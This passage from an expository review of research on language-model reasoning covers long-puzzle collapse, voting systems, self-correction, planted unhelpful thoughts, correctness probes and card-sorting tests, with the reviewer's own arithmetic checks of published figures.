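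The objection doesn't affect the result for three pairs, but that result doesn't seem to hold for reasoning models in general. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable crossings. The model had little trouble when the boat held two people, which allows at most three pairs to cross, or when it held four, even with 100 pairs. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat that held three.

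The puzzle is easy with a boat for four because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across, one pair at a time. No actor is ever separated from their agent, so no crossing can break the rule. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings, but the solver only has to find one short routine. That routine isn't available with five pairs and a boat for three. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty across puzzles, though it works fairly well within Tower of Hanoi.

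Shojaee and colleagues report about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but only four in River Crossing. They similarly suggest that the models had seen few of the larger River Crossing puzzles in training, because these are rare on the web. This part of their work bears most directly on unfamiliar tasks, but without the training data they can't tell whether the models failed because the puzzle was rare or because it was hard.

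### Programs and supplied algorithms

When Lawsen asked models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, they nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had failed to write out the moves for eight discs. Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate the success rate reliably, but the result fits later work on another long task. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), frontier models solved 1% of deeply nested circuit problems without tools and 88% when they could run code.

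Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so having a model write one reveals little about its reasoning. They are right that Lawsen's test can't show whether a model understands the recursive method or remembers a famous program. But the test does show that the models had access to the method, so it is hard to explain their failure on eight discs by saying they didn't know how to solve the puzzle.

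This also makes the result with the supplied algorithm less surprising. For Tower of Hanoi, the prompt gave the standard recursive procedure, which the models could already produce, so supplying it added nothing new. For Checker Jumping, the prompt gave a search procedure that tries each possible move and backs up after a dead end. Carrying that out by hand can take far more steps than the solution contains. The result is still evidence that the models had trouble executing a procedure, but the Checker Jumping test was harder than following a list of instructions.

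### One move at a time

If accumulated errors are the problem, checking each move before going on to the next should help. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system that solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, making 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. Each request to the model contained only the information needed for a single move. The system discarded answers that showed signs of error, such as the wrong format, and repeated the request until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other.

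If the right answer has probability $p$ above one half and competes with a single wrong answer, it wins the vote with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

If a model gets 99% of moves right, requiring a lead of three votes gives it about a 34% chance of solving the 20-disc puzzle without an error. Requiring a lead of four raises this to about 99%. Meyerson and colleagues found that fairly small models without long reasoning were good enough. But people decided how to divide the task and check the answers, so the whole system's success doesn't show that the model could have organised the work itself.

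Voting fails when a model makes the same mistake most of the time. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found this in Checker Jumping with models including GPT-5.2, set to low reasoning. The prompt contained a strategy that always works, and the models had no tools. When GPT-5.2 made one move per request and the system took a vote on each move, the model solved every puzzle with 14 checkers of each colour, none with 15, and 96% with 16.

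The reason was a handful of positions where the model was usually wrong. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue checker to a long row of them when it wrote out the new board, while o4-mini tended to leave out a red one. Most errors in Checker Jumping were mistakes like these in writing out the board, and the models had usually chosen the right move. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would help but did not test this.

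Their remedy was to have the model write eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed. The system then chose the next move by a vote among sequences that started from the current position and the one before it. This raised GPT-5.2's success rate with 15 checkers of each colour from zero to 100%. Positions that the model usually got wrong when it started from them were often easier when it reached them from an earlier position. Isolating each move completely had removed context that the model could use to correct itself.

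### Models from late 2025

Similar failures appear in newer models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. The models included GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped sharply on larger ones, often by more than 50%, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

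Utsho and colleagues treat a sudden drop in accuracy as a sign that models rely on rough patterns, since they expect real algorithmic reasoning to degrade gradually. Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of that idea, because their formula for accumulated errors gives a steep drop even for a solver that uses the right algorithm throughout and makes an error once every few hundred moves. They also define the point of collapse as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, and any declining curve has such a point.

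The drop in accuracy on longer puzzles has now appeared in several models and holds up despite the objections about output length and impossible puzzles. The claim that it reveals a basic limit on reasoning is much weaker, because the same kinds of model succeed when they can write a program or when a system checks each move.

### A long task that the model already knows

The prompt for Tower of Hanoi states the rules and the goal, and the models can produce the standard method from memory. The simulator checks the moves only after the model has finished, so the model gets no outside information during the attempt. The puzzle mainly tests the fourth of the five steps of adaptation, carrying out a plan without mistakes. A model can catch its own errors by tracking the discs, but it has no hidden rule to discover.

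Choosing a method matters too. A model that can't reliably list 1,023 moves one by one would do better to write a program that generates them, as the coding agents did when writing Brainfuck directly failed. The Apple test did not allow this. In the experiments that split the puzzle into single moves, the researchers chose the method for the model.

A system could therefore succeed at this puzzle and fail at an unfamiliar game, or the reverse. For example, a system that writes a million correct moves may be unable to work out what an unlabelled key does, while a model that loses its place at move 100 may work it out after pressing the key twice.

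## Whether models notice their own errors and recover

To recover from its illegal move in the Tower of Hanoi, Qwen3-4B would have had to notice that something was wrong, find the bad move, and continue differently from there. A solver can have one of these abilities without the others. An accountant whose books don't balance knows there is an error but may need a day to find it, and an engineer may know which beam is failing but not have a better design.

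Reasoning models often write phrases such as "wait, let me reconsider", but not every such phrase marks a recovery from an error. Training has made these phrases likely at certain points, and a model can write one before rechecking a step that was already right or before making the same mistake again in other words. To find out whether reconsidering helps, experimenters have to compare the answers that follow it with the answers the model would otherwise have given.

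### Correction with and without outside feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested a simple form of self-correction. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, software checked each answer against the correct one and stopped the process when they matched. In the other, the model decided whether to keep its answer.

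| Model | Questions | First answer | Revised, software stops at the right answer | Revised twice, no outside help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | School mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | School mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The improvements with outside help are less impressive than they look. Each common-sense question has five options, so a solver that learns its answer is wrong and then guesses among the other four has a 50% chance of finding the right one in two more tries. Such guessing would have raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to about 88%, nearly the score it reached, and GPT-4's to 91%, higher than its actual score.

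A little algebra shows why unaided revision so often makes things worse. Let $p$ be the share of first answers that are right, $f$ the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after revision is $p(1-s) + (1-p)f$, which is an improvement only if

$$\frac{f}{s} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

When half of a model's first answers are right, revising them raises accuracy as long as the model fixes wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. GPT-4 started at 95.5% in school mathematics, so it would have had to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge well enough when to leave an answer alone.

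A strong model's remaining errors may also be harder to fix. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a 2026 study by Li measured error detection, location and correction separately, and weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did.

Gains from extra computation can also look like self-correction. When three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's answers to school mathematics problems, they answered 83.0% correctly, using nine responses in total. A majority vote among nine independent responses answered 88.2% correctly.

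Revision can also raise a score simply by supplying a readable final answer where the first attempt had none. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) reports that revision raised the accuracy of Hy3, a large recent model, by 8 points on school mathematics and by 27.5 points on a general knowledge test. But many of Hy3's first attempts had no readable final answer, probably because the model ran out of tokens before stating one. On questions where both attempts had a readable answer, revision didn't change accuracy. Nemotron, another large model, showed the same pattern in school mathematics. These results are exploratory because they cover only some of the questions, but the problem could affect any comparison of first and revised answers.

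Outside feedback doesn't guarantee recovery either. GPT-5.4 still scored 0% in Whitespace, one of the esoteric programming languages, after five rounds with error messages. An error message shows that the program is wrong, and sometimes where, but not what to write instead. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, calls feedback quality the main bottleneck, since a separately trained critic improves reasoning more than self-criticism does. It adds that when an error comes from missing knowledge, a model can't discover what is missing by reviewing its own work. That is a serious limitation on an unfamiliar task, unless the model can find the missing facts by trying something out.

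### The "aha moment"

The models in these early tests had no special training in long reasoning. DeepSeek's evidence that such training produces backtracking came from R1-Zero, a 2025 model made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. During training, R1-Zero began going back over what it had written, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively" often mark this behaviour.

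However, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, already wrote "Aha" and "wait" in some of its answers to 500 mathematics problems. R1-Zero reconsidered more often than the base model, but the answers in which it did so were not necessarily more accurate. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites a similar finding from another training experiment, where reflective text appeared before reinforcement learning began. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) traces the behaviour to the first stage of training, when a model only learns to predict text. Given incorrect reasoning followed by "Wait,", a model could continue by writing that it had got the problem wrong.

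*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) reviews many more results of this kind and some contrary ones. Researchers have reported that self-verification emerged from reinforcement learning in models with a trillion weights. But they did not report how often the base models already wrote the relevant phrases, so their results can't show how much the training added.

A base model can pick up the phrase "wait, that can't be right" from the internet, where many people write it. Reinforcement learning could still teach the model to use the phrase at better moments and to follow it with a useful check. We can't tell whether this happened just from knowing where the phrase came from.

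### Unhelpful thoughts planted in the chain

Recognising bad reasoning and recovering from it turn out to be quite different abilities. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested both with the same texts. One of their problems gives the values of a degree-5 polynomial at six points and asks for $p(8)$, which is 3/56. They paired each problem with several kinds of unhelpful text:

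- rambling that says nothing about the problem
- the solution to an unrelated question, such as one about photosynthesis
- the solution to a slightly different problem, such as finding $p(6)$ for a degree-3 polynomial
- a faulty solution to the right problem, such as one that concludes $p(8) = 1/9$

The main models were five versions of R1-Distill, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. When asked directly, most of them recognised the rambling, the unrelated solutions and the solutions to slightly different problems. The large models identified the unrelated solutions almost perfectly. All the models had much more trouble recognising the faulty solutions, and they were worse at judging whether a solution was correct than at solving the same problem from scratch.

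Yang and colleagues then put these texts at the start of the model's own chain of thought and let it continue. Every kind of text lowered accuracy, in the worst case by 92% of its original value. Larger models were better at recognising unrelated text but worse at recovering from short pieces of it. When given the first tenth of an unrelated solution, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest.

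The researchers also read 30 successes and 30 failures of the 70-billion-weight model after it had received these short pieces of planted text. In 16 of the successes, the model noticed that it was working on the wrong question. In 28 of the failures, it continued in the direction of the planted text. Yet 29 of the 30 failures contained at least one moment of apparent reconsideration, in which the model rechecked a step within the wrong line of reasoning but didn't return to the question. These moments were therefore almost no help in telling whether the model had noticed the real problem.

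Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the planted text helped most with faulty solutions and complete solutions to slightly different problems. It raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points, but accuracy still reached no more than about half its normal level. Telling the model in the prompt to find and correct mistakes made almost no difference.

The gap between recognising errors and recovering from them is large, but the recovery test was also harder. In the recognition test, the instructions told the model what kind of fault to look for, such as text that solved a different question. The model had no such prompt during its own reasoning. The planted text was also unfamiliar, since a model normally continues a chain that it wrote itself. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) avoids part of this problem by disturbing a model's own chain at fixed points.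 It reports that changes of style, as well as errors, can make recovery harder. Some of the drop in the tests by Yang and colleagues may therefore come from the unfamiliar text.

A model that answers correctly after a planted error may not have noticed the error. It may have ignored the planted text and solved the problem from the beginning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) checks for this with a version of the test that hides the question.

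*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) identifies noticing errors during reasoning as the main weakness. It covers four open models with no special training in long reasoning, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. When the experimenters inserted expressions of uncertainty into the chain, the models tended to move away from the wrong path, but they didn't reliably produce such expressions themselves. Even when the experimenters showed them where the error was, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems, so better noticing alone would have left most of the errors uncorrected.

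Comparable tests of the leading commercial models are hard to run. Yang and colleagues couldn't include o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because their developers didn't give outsiders access to the chains of thought.

### Signals of correctness inside the model

A model might compute information that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones but not use it. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for such information in the hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. The researchers split each chain of thought into sections that ended in an intermediate answer, and recorded the hidden state at the end of each section. They then trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict from the hidden state whether the answer was correct.

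The table gives the results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Each number is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Probe trained on | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | AIME | Logic questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
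| Logic questions | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The hidden states clearly carry some signal about correctness. This signal was stronger in larger models, and a probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored above 0.9 on AIME problems. It was also stronger in R1-Distill-Llama-8B than in the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Part of the signal appeared early. A tenth of the way through a section, the probe's accuracy was only 14 points below its peak of 79%.

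Zhang and colleagues then ended the reasoning once the probe scored an intermediate answer highly enough. This reduced token use by up to 24% without lowering accuracy. The models had often kept reasoning after reaching a right answer, even though a simple classifier could detect from their hidden states that they could stop.

The evidence does not show that the models "know" when they are right. The experimenters trained the probe using correct answers, which a model does not have when it attempts a new task. The probe also does not transfer reliably between subjects. After training on school mathematics, it was only slightly better than guessing on the logic questions. A probe trained on competition mathematics could rank AIME answers reasonably well, but its estimates of their chance of being correct were off by 28 percentage points on average. Saving tokens is also a fairly easy test,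 because most intermediate answers from strong reasoning models were already correct.

### Changes of strategy in mid-chain

If reconsideration leads to real insight, chains of thought in which a model changes its strategy should be more accurate than others. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested this prediction on more than a million chains in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026). They trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama models with reinforcement learning on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way on a grid. GPT-4o judged whether each chain contained a real change of strategy, and its judgements agreed well with human raters'.

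| Model | Task | Chains with a change of strategy | Accuracy without a change | Accuracy with a change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o | Mathematics | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |

In mathematics, models rarely changed strategy, and accuracy was much lower when they did. DeepSeek-R1 was also less accurate when it changed strategy (20.4%, compared with 54.3% when it did not), but the paper gives conflicting figures for how often this happened. In the crosswords, reasoning chains with a change of strategy were more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers compared chains for the same clue.

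The paper's main comparison, 2.57% accuracy with a change and 16.44% without, is misleading because it pools all three tasks for the smallest model. More than four-fifths of the changes occurred in Rush Hour, where the model almost never succeeded with or without a change.

Even within mathematics, the table exaggerates the effect. Models change strategy more often on some problems than on others, and those problems may be harder. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared different attempts at the same problem, the gap for Qwen2.5-1.5B shrank from 18 points to about 8. A model may also change strategy because its attempt is already going badly, in which case the change didn't cause the trouble. So although a change of strategy is not a reliable sign of success, the results don't show that it does harm.

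The researchers also ran Qwen2.5-1.5B again after it had answered, with a cue that it needed to reconsider and think step by step. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with the largest gains on problems where the model had been least certain about its next tokens. Accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point on the crosswords and hardly at all on Rush Hour.

In mathematics, the second run fixed 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones, about 23% of each group. Accuracy rose because there were about twice as many wrong answers to begin with. Random variation between runs would fix and spoil equal numbers of answers on average, so it doesn't fully explain the gain. But the similar rates give little sign that the model could tell which answers needed changing, and they would have lowered accuracy for a model that started above 50%.

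### Too much switching and too little

A model can also drop a good approach too soon. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, call this underthinking. In their main example, QwQ-32B-Preview began a geometry problem with an approach that could have worked, but dropped it after 411 tokens. It then tried 24 more approaches over another 7,270 tokens and finally guessed.

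Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models used more than three times as many tokens in wrong answers as in right ones, and changed approach about five times as often. They counted every move to a new line of thought. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that such changes were rare, but they used a stricter definition and tested mostly much smaller models.

Hard problems could cause models both to switch approaches and to answer wrongly, so Wang and colleagues checked whether the abandoned approaches were promising. Two other reasoning models, given the correct answer, judged whether each approach could lead to it. By this measure, more than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one promising approach.

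That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judges wrongly approved about 18% of bad approaches in a check on 90 problems. If these mistakes were independent, the judges would approve at least one approach in 87% of responses that contained ten bad approaches and no good ones. The mistakes are probably not independent, but long responses still give the judges many chances to approve a bad approach.

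Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues cut the odds of switching words such as "alternatively" by a factor of about 20 during the first 600 tokens of each line of thought, without changing the model's weights. QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, but it gained only 0.6 points on the hardest MATH500 problems and 1.5 points on graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on AIME rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%, although its number of switching words fell by more than half. Prompting R1 to finish every idea did not help.

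Premature switching was therefore a real problem for QwQ, but probably a minor one for R1. A fixed penalty on switching discourages good switches as well as bad ones, and Wang and colleagues found that a strong, long-lasting penalty could lower accuracy. On an unfamiliar task, the first idea is more likely to be wrong, so discouraging switches could do more harm than it did on competition mathematics.

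The opposite problem is repeating the same reasoning. The token savings from the probe suggest that models often do this after finding the right answer, when it only wastes time. Repetition does more harm when the approach is wrong. Qwen3-32B, for example, kept returning to the familiar solutions of puzzles that had been altered. To avoid both problems, a model needs a reasonable estimate of whether its current approach will work.

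### Predicting success and revising the prediction

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their chances of success on 1,140 short programming tasks, then tested them on the same tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. Claude models were an exception and improved with general ability.

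In another experiment, ten models worked on real software repairs, taking up to 70 actions per repair. After each action, they estimated their chance of eventual success. Most models' estimates did not improve as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to because a longer task gives a model more information. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on repairs that eventually succeeded, but it also rose slowly on those that failed. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident.

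The four reasoning models, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025, performed about as well as the other models or worse. The estimates are self-reports and may not match whatever guides a model's behaviour. In a related test, though, the models' decisions were consistent with the probabilities they gave.

In that test, Barkan and colleagues also told the models when they had failed. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying a dollar for a success and charging a dollar for a failure, and chose the contracts so that the model could complete about half of them. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the input so the model could learn from them. The researchers had to turn reasoning off for the reasoning models, because otherwise a model could have solved the task before giving its estimate.

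GPT-4.1 hardly changed its decisions or its estimates of how likely it was to succeed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned that it failed often and became more cautious, accepting about half the contracts from the fifth onwards, and its profits rose. But it did not get better at predicting which tasks it could do, and every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50%.

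## Card sorting: a rule that changes without notice

Barkan and colleagues told their models when they had failed, but a failed contract gave little hint of what to do differently. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists have used since the 1940s, has so few alternatives that we can follow each one. The player sees four option cards and matches each new card to one of them by colour, shape or number. The experimenter doesn't say which attribute counts, only whether each match is "correct" or "incorrect". After a run of correct answers, the experimenter changes the rule without saying so.

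The test is sensitive to damage to the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain that helps people switch between tasks. The characteristic error is perseveration, which here means continuing to sort by the old rule.

### One change of rule, card by card

Suppose the option cards show (1) one red triangle, (2) two green stars, (3) three yellow crosses and (4) four blue circles. The player has been sorting by colour and getting every card right. The experimenter now changes the rule to number.

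| New card | Option by colour | Option by shape | Option by number | Player chooses | Feedback | Rules still possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three red circles | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Incorrect | Shape, number |
| Two blue triangles | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Incorrect | Number |
| Four green crosses | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | Correct | Number |

The player couldn't have avoided the first error, because nothing had yet indicated a change. That error rules out colour, assuming the player didn't misread the card. The player then reasonably guesses shape, and the second error leaves only number.

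Some cards are more informative. A card with two red triangles matches option 1 by both colour and shape, so if option 1 is wrong, the player can eliminate both rules at once. If option 1 is right, the player still doesn't know which of the two rules applies.

### Poor scores and near-perfect ones

Three studies from 2025 gave this test to language models and reached very different conclusions. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) tested six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families. Each model sorted 102 cards, described in words, under 30 variations of the prompt. The models chose correctly 27% to 44% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice among four options and 70% to 80% for typical adults in earlier studies. They did no better after many cards under the same rule than after a few, and their accuracy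 fell as the dialogue went on.

*Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) reported that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well as people. Each player's score was the number of categories completed within 64 cards, and completing a category took ten correct answers in a row. In the best condition, the models averaged between 4.6 and 5.0 categories, compared with 4.73 for 30 human participants.

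*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 120 people. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got significantly more cards right than the people did, and DeepSeek-R1 did as well as the people. The four better models came close to the score of a simple strategy that keeps sorting by the same attribute after a correct answer and switches after an incorrect one.

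### The effect of writing out the reasoning

De Langis and colleagues chose not to test reasoning models or ask for chain of thought. They argue that the human version requires fast responses and so prevents deliberate thinking. Hao and colleagues tested each model with and without chain of thought, showing the cards both as text and as images. The table gives the average number of categories completed.

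| Model | Text, answer only | Text, chain of thought | Images, answer only | Images, chain of thought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.4 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

Counting completed categories is a severe measure, since one error resets the count of ten correct cards. But the error counts that Hao and colleagues report can be converted to ordinary accuracy. With text and no chain of thought, the three models sorted between 37% and 39% of the cards correctly, within the range that de Langis and colleagues found. With a chain of thought, they sorted between 84% and 87% correctly, compared with about 85% for the human participants.

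Most of the apparent conflict therefore disappears once the conditions match. Each model had the same weights in both columns, so differences between model generations can't explain the jump. Special training in long reasoning wasn't necessary either, because all three were ordinary models that wrote out their steps when prompted. The six open models might not also have reached human level with a chain of thought, since they are mostly smaller and de Langis and colleagues didn't try it.

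A warning that the rule would change doesn't explain the conflicting results either. De Langis and colleagues gave their models this warning and an example of each of the three rules, and the models still did badly. Li and colleagues went further and advised players to adjust their rule after an error, which is half of the near-optimal strategy. But the human participants received the same advice, so it can't explain why the models outperformed them.

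Li and colleagues also asked the models for a brief reason with every choice, and included all earlier reasons and results in each new prompt. A model could therefore read that it had matched by colour in the last round and failed. Without this record, it has to work out from the cards which attribute each earlier choice followed before writing a single number. The human participants didn't see this written history, so the models had an advantage in memory.

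To check whether the wording mattered, Li and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 15 variants that changed the story, the role it played or the randomness of its output. The pattern of errors stayed much the same. None of the variants removed the written reasons, and the comparison by Hao and colleagues suggests that removing them would have had a much larger effect.

### Counting perseverative errors

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered without a chain of thought, it completed one category in about half of its text runs and none in the others. Runs without a completed category have no perseverative errors, because there is no old rule to return to. The average of 15.9 perseverative errors across all text runs therefore means about 32 in each run where the rule changed, out of roughly 48 remaining cards. In these runs, Claude kept following the first rule for about two-thirds of the cards after the change.

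With a chain of thought, Claude averaged 6.3 perseverative errors while completing five categories. That is close to the minimum, because a player normally makes one error under the old rule each time the rule changes.

Even a perfect player would make mostly perseverative errors, because each rule change causes one unavoidable perseverative error and then another kind of error only about half the time. A high share of perseverative errors can therefore come from making few other mistakes, and only the number beyond the unavoidable ones is a sign of rigidity. This affects how to interpret a result from Li and colleagues, who found that people made more random errors than perseverative ones, while all the models except DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern. They present this as part of the evidence that models make decisions in a non-human way.

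### Ten newer models and eleven people

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) avoids this problem by counting a choice as perseverative only if it follows a rule that feedback since the last change has already eliminated. Card sorting is one of three tests in its benchmark, NeuroCognition. Ten models from 2025 sorted text and image versions of the cards, reasoning before every answer.

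A player finishes a rule by giving five correct answers in a row. The easier version uses each of the three rules twice and allows 64 guesses. The harder version adds background colour as a fourth attribute, which makes eight rules in all, and allows 96. If $g_i$ is the number of guesses that rule $i$ takes, $n_c$ the number of rules the player finishes and $N$ the number of rules in the test, the score is

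$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c}\frac{5}{g_i}$$

The player in the example above makes two wrong guesses and then five right ones, which gives 5/7, or about 0.71. Trying number before shape would have given 5/6, or about 0.83. The player can't know which to try first, so even ideal play averages about 0.77 on changes like this one. Cards that eliminate two rules at once can raise the average a little.

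A score of 0.8 is therefore close to perfect play. On the easier version, a player who found the first rule immediately and made one wrong guess after each of the five rule changes would score 0.861. Gemini 3 Pro scored exactly this on images.

| Player | Text, 3 attributes | Text, 4 attributes | Images, 3 attributes | Images, 4 attributes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, with a record of earlier moves | 0.859 | 0.825 | 0.855 | 0.813 |
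| People, without a record | 0.815 | 0.792 | 0.786 | 0.737 |
| GPT-5 | 0.848 | 0.815 | 0.824 | 0.794 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.804 | 0.776 | 0.861 | 0.806 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.764 | 0.773 | 0.800 | 0.710 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.841 | 0.825 | 0.107 | 0.077 |
| o4-mini | 0.789 | 0.792 | 0.347 | 0.277 |
| GLM-4.5V | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.108 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.230 | 0.233 | 0.420 | 0.071 |

The human baseline comes from 11 young adults, who averaged 0.782 when they had to remember their earlier moves and 0.838 when they could see them. The models always had the full history in their input, so 0.838 is the fair comparison. GPT-5 averaged 0.820 over the four versions and Gemini 3 Pro 0.812. Both scored slightly below the people who could see their earlier moves, but the gap is smaller than the amount by which people typically differ from one another.

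### Misread cards and forgotten rules

Grok 4.1 Fast did as well as people on the text version but almost completely failed on the image version. The rules changed in the same way in both, so the model probably had trouble reading the cards rather than trouble giving up an old rule.

Hao and colleagues had already found signs of this in older models by asking them to describe the cards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes, and it completed almost as many categories with images as with text. GPT-4o got the number of symbols wrong on 3.4% of the cards. Each display has five cards, so if these mistakes were independent, about one display in six would contain a miscounted card. GPT-4o completed 2.5 categories with images and 4.6 with text.

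Misreadings do more damage here than in a test of separate questions. A model that miscounts the symbols may choose the wrong card while following the right rule, be told it was incorrect, and abandon the rule. It then has to search for the rule again, using feedback that it may also misinterpret.

This matters for one of the main findings of Haznitrama and colleagues, that the weaker models on images made most of their errors after finding the right rule. They count a rule as found after three correct answers in a row. On the harder image version, o4-mini was wrong on 44% of the cards that followed such a run, barely lower than its 47% error rate on all cards.

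Haznitrama and colleagues say the models drift away from a rule they had learned or return to one that feedback had ruled out. That may be right, but a model that still has the rule makes the same kind of error when it misreads a card. Three correct answers can also come partly from luck, or from cards that match on two attributes. The paper calculates its error rates over different sets of turns, so the rates alone can't show that most errors came late.

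Haznitrama and colleagues also tested adding automatic notes that listed the attributes the model had recently matched and whether each match was correct. The notes tended to help, most clearly on the harder image version, though even there the improvement fell just short of statistical significance. This fits the idea that a written record of rejected rules is useful when the cards are hard to read.

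But poor vision can't explain every failure. Qwen3-VL-235B scored only 0.230 on the easier text version. On 73% of the turns where feedback had eliminated at least one rule, it chose an eliminated rule. It reasoned before every answer, so a chain of thought isn't enough to prevent perseveration.

GLM-4.5V is an even more striking case, because its text score fell from 0.773 to 0.309 when the fourth attribute was added. On the harder version, it gave about 18 correct answers in 96 guesses and finished three of the eight rules on average. Finishing three rules takes 15 correct answers, leaving about three for the rules it did not finish. On those rules it was right far less often than someone choosing at random, and 68% of its choices on the relevant turns followed an eliminated rule. This could happen if the model never tried background colour, even though the prompt listed it. Whenever background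 colour was the rule, the model would then cycle through the other three attributes and nearly always be wrong.

### Switching between listed rules

The stronger models clearly adapt in this test, because they change what they do in response to the feedback. But the test demands much less than most unfamiliar tasks. Noticing a failure is one of the five steps of adaptation described earlier, and here the feedback tells the model when it has failed. The prompt used by Haznitrama and colleagues also states that an incorrect answer means either a mistake or a change of rule, and it lists the alternatives. Carrying out a new strategy then takes a single choice.

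The test requires little, since a player who remembers only the last result scores almost as well as one who remembers every eliminated rule. The first player keeps the attribute after a correct answer and otherwise switches at random to one of the other two. With three attributes and cards that never match on two at once, this player makes an average of two wrong guesses per rule change, while the second makes one and a half. These averages correspond to scores of about 0.74 and 0.77 on the NeuroCognition scale. A high score therefore shows that a model can use feedback consistently, but not that it can conduct a long or clever search.

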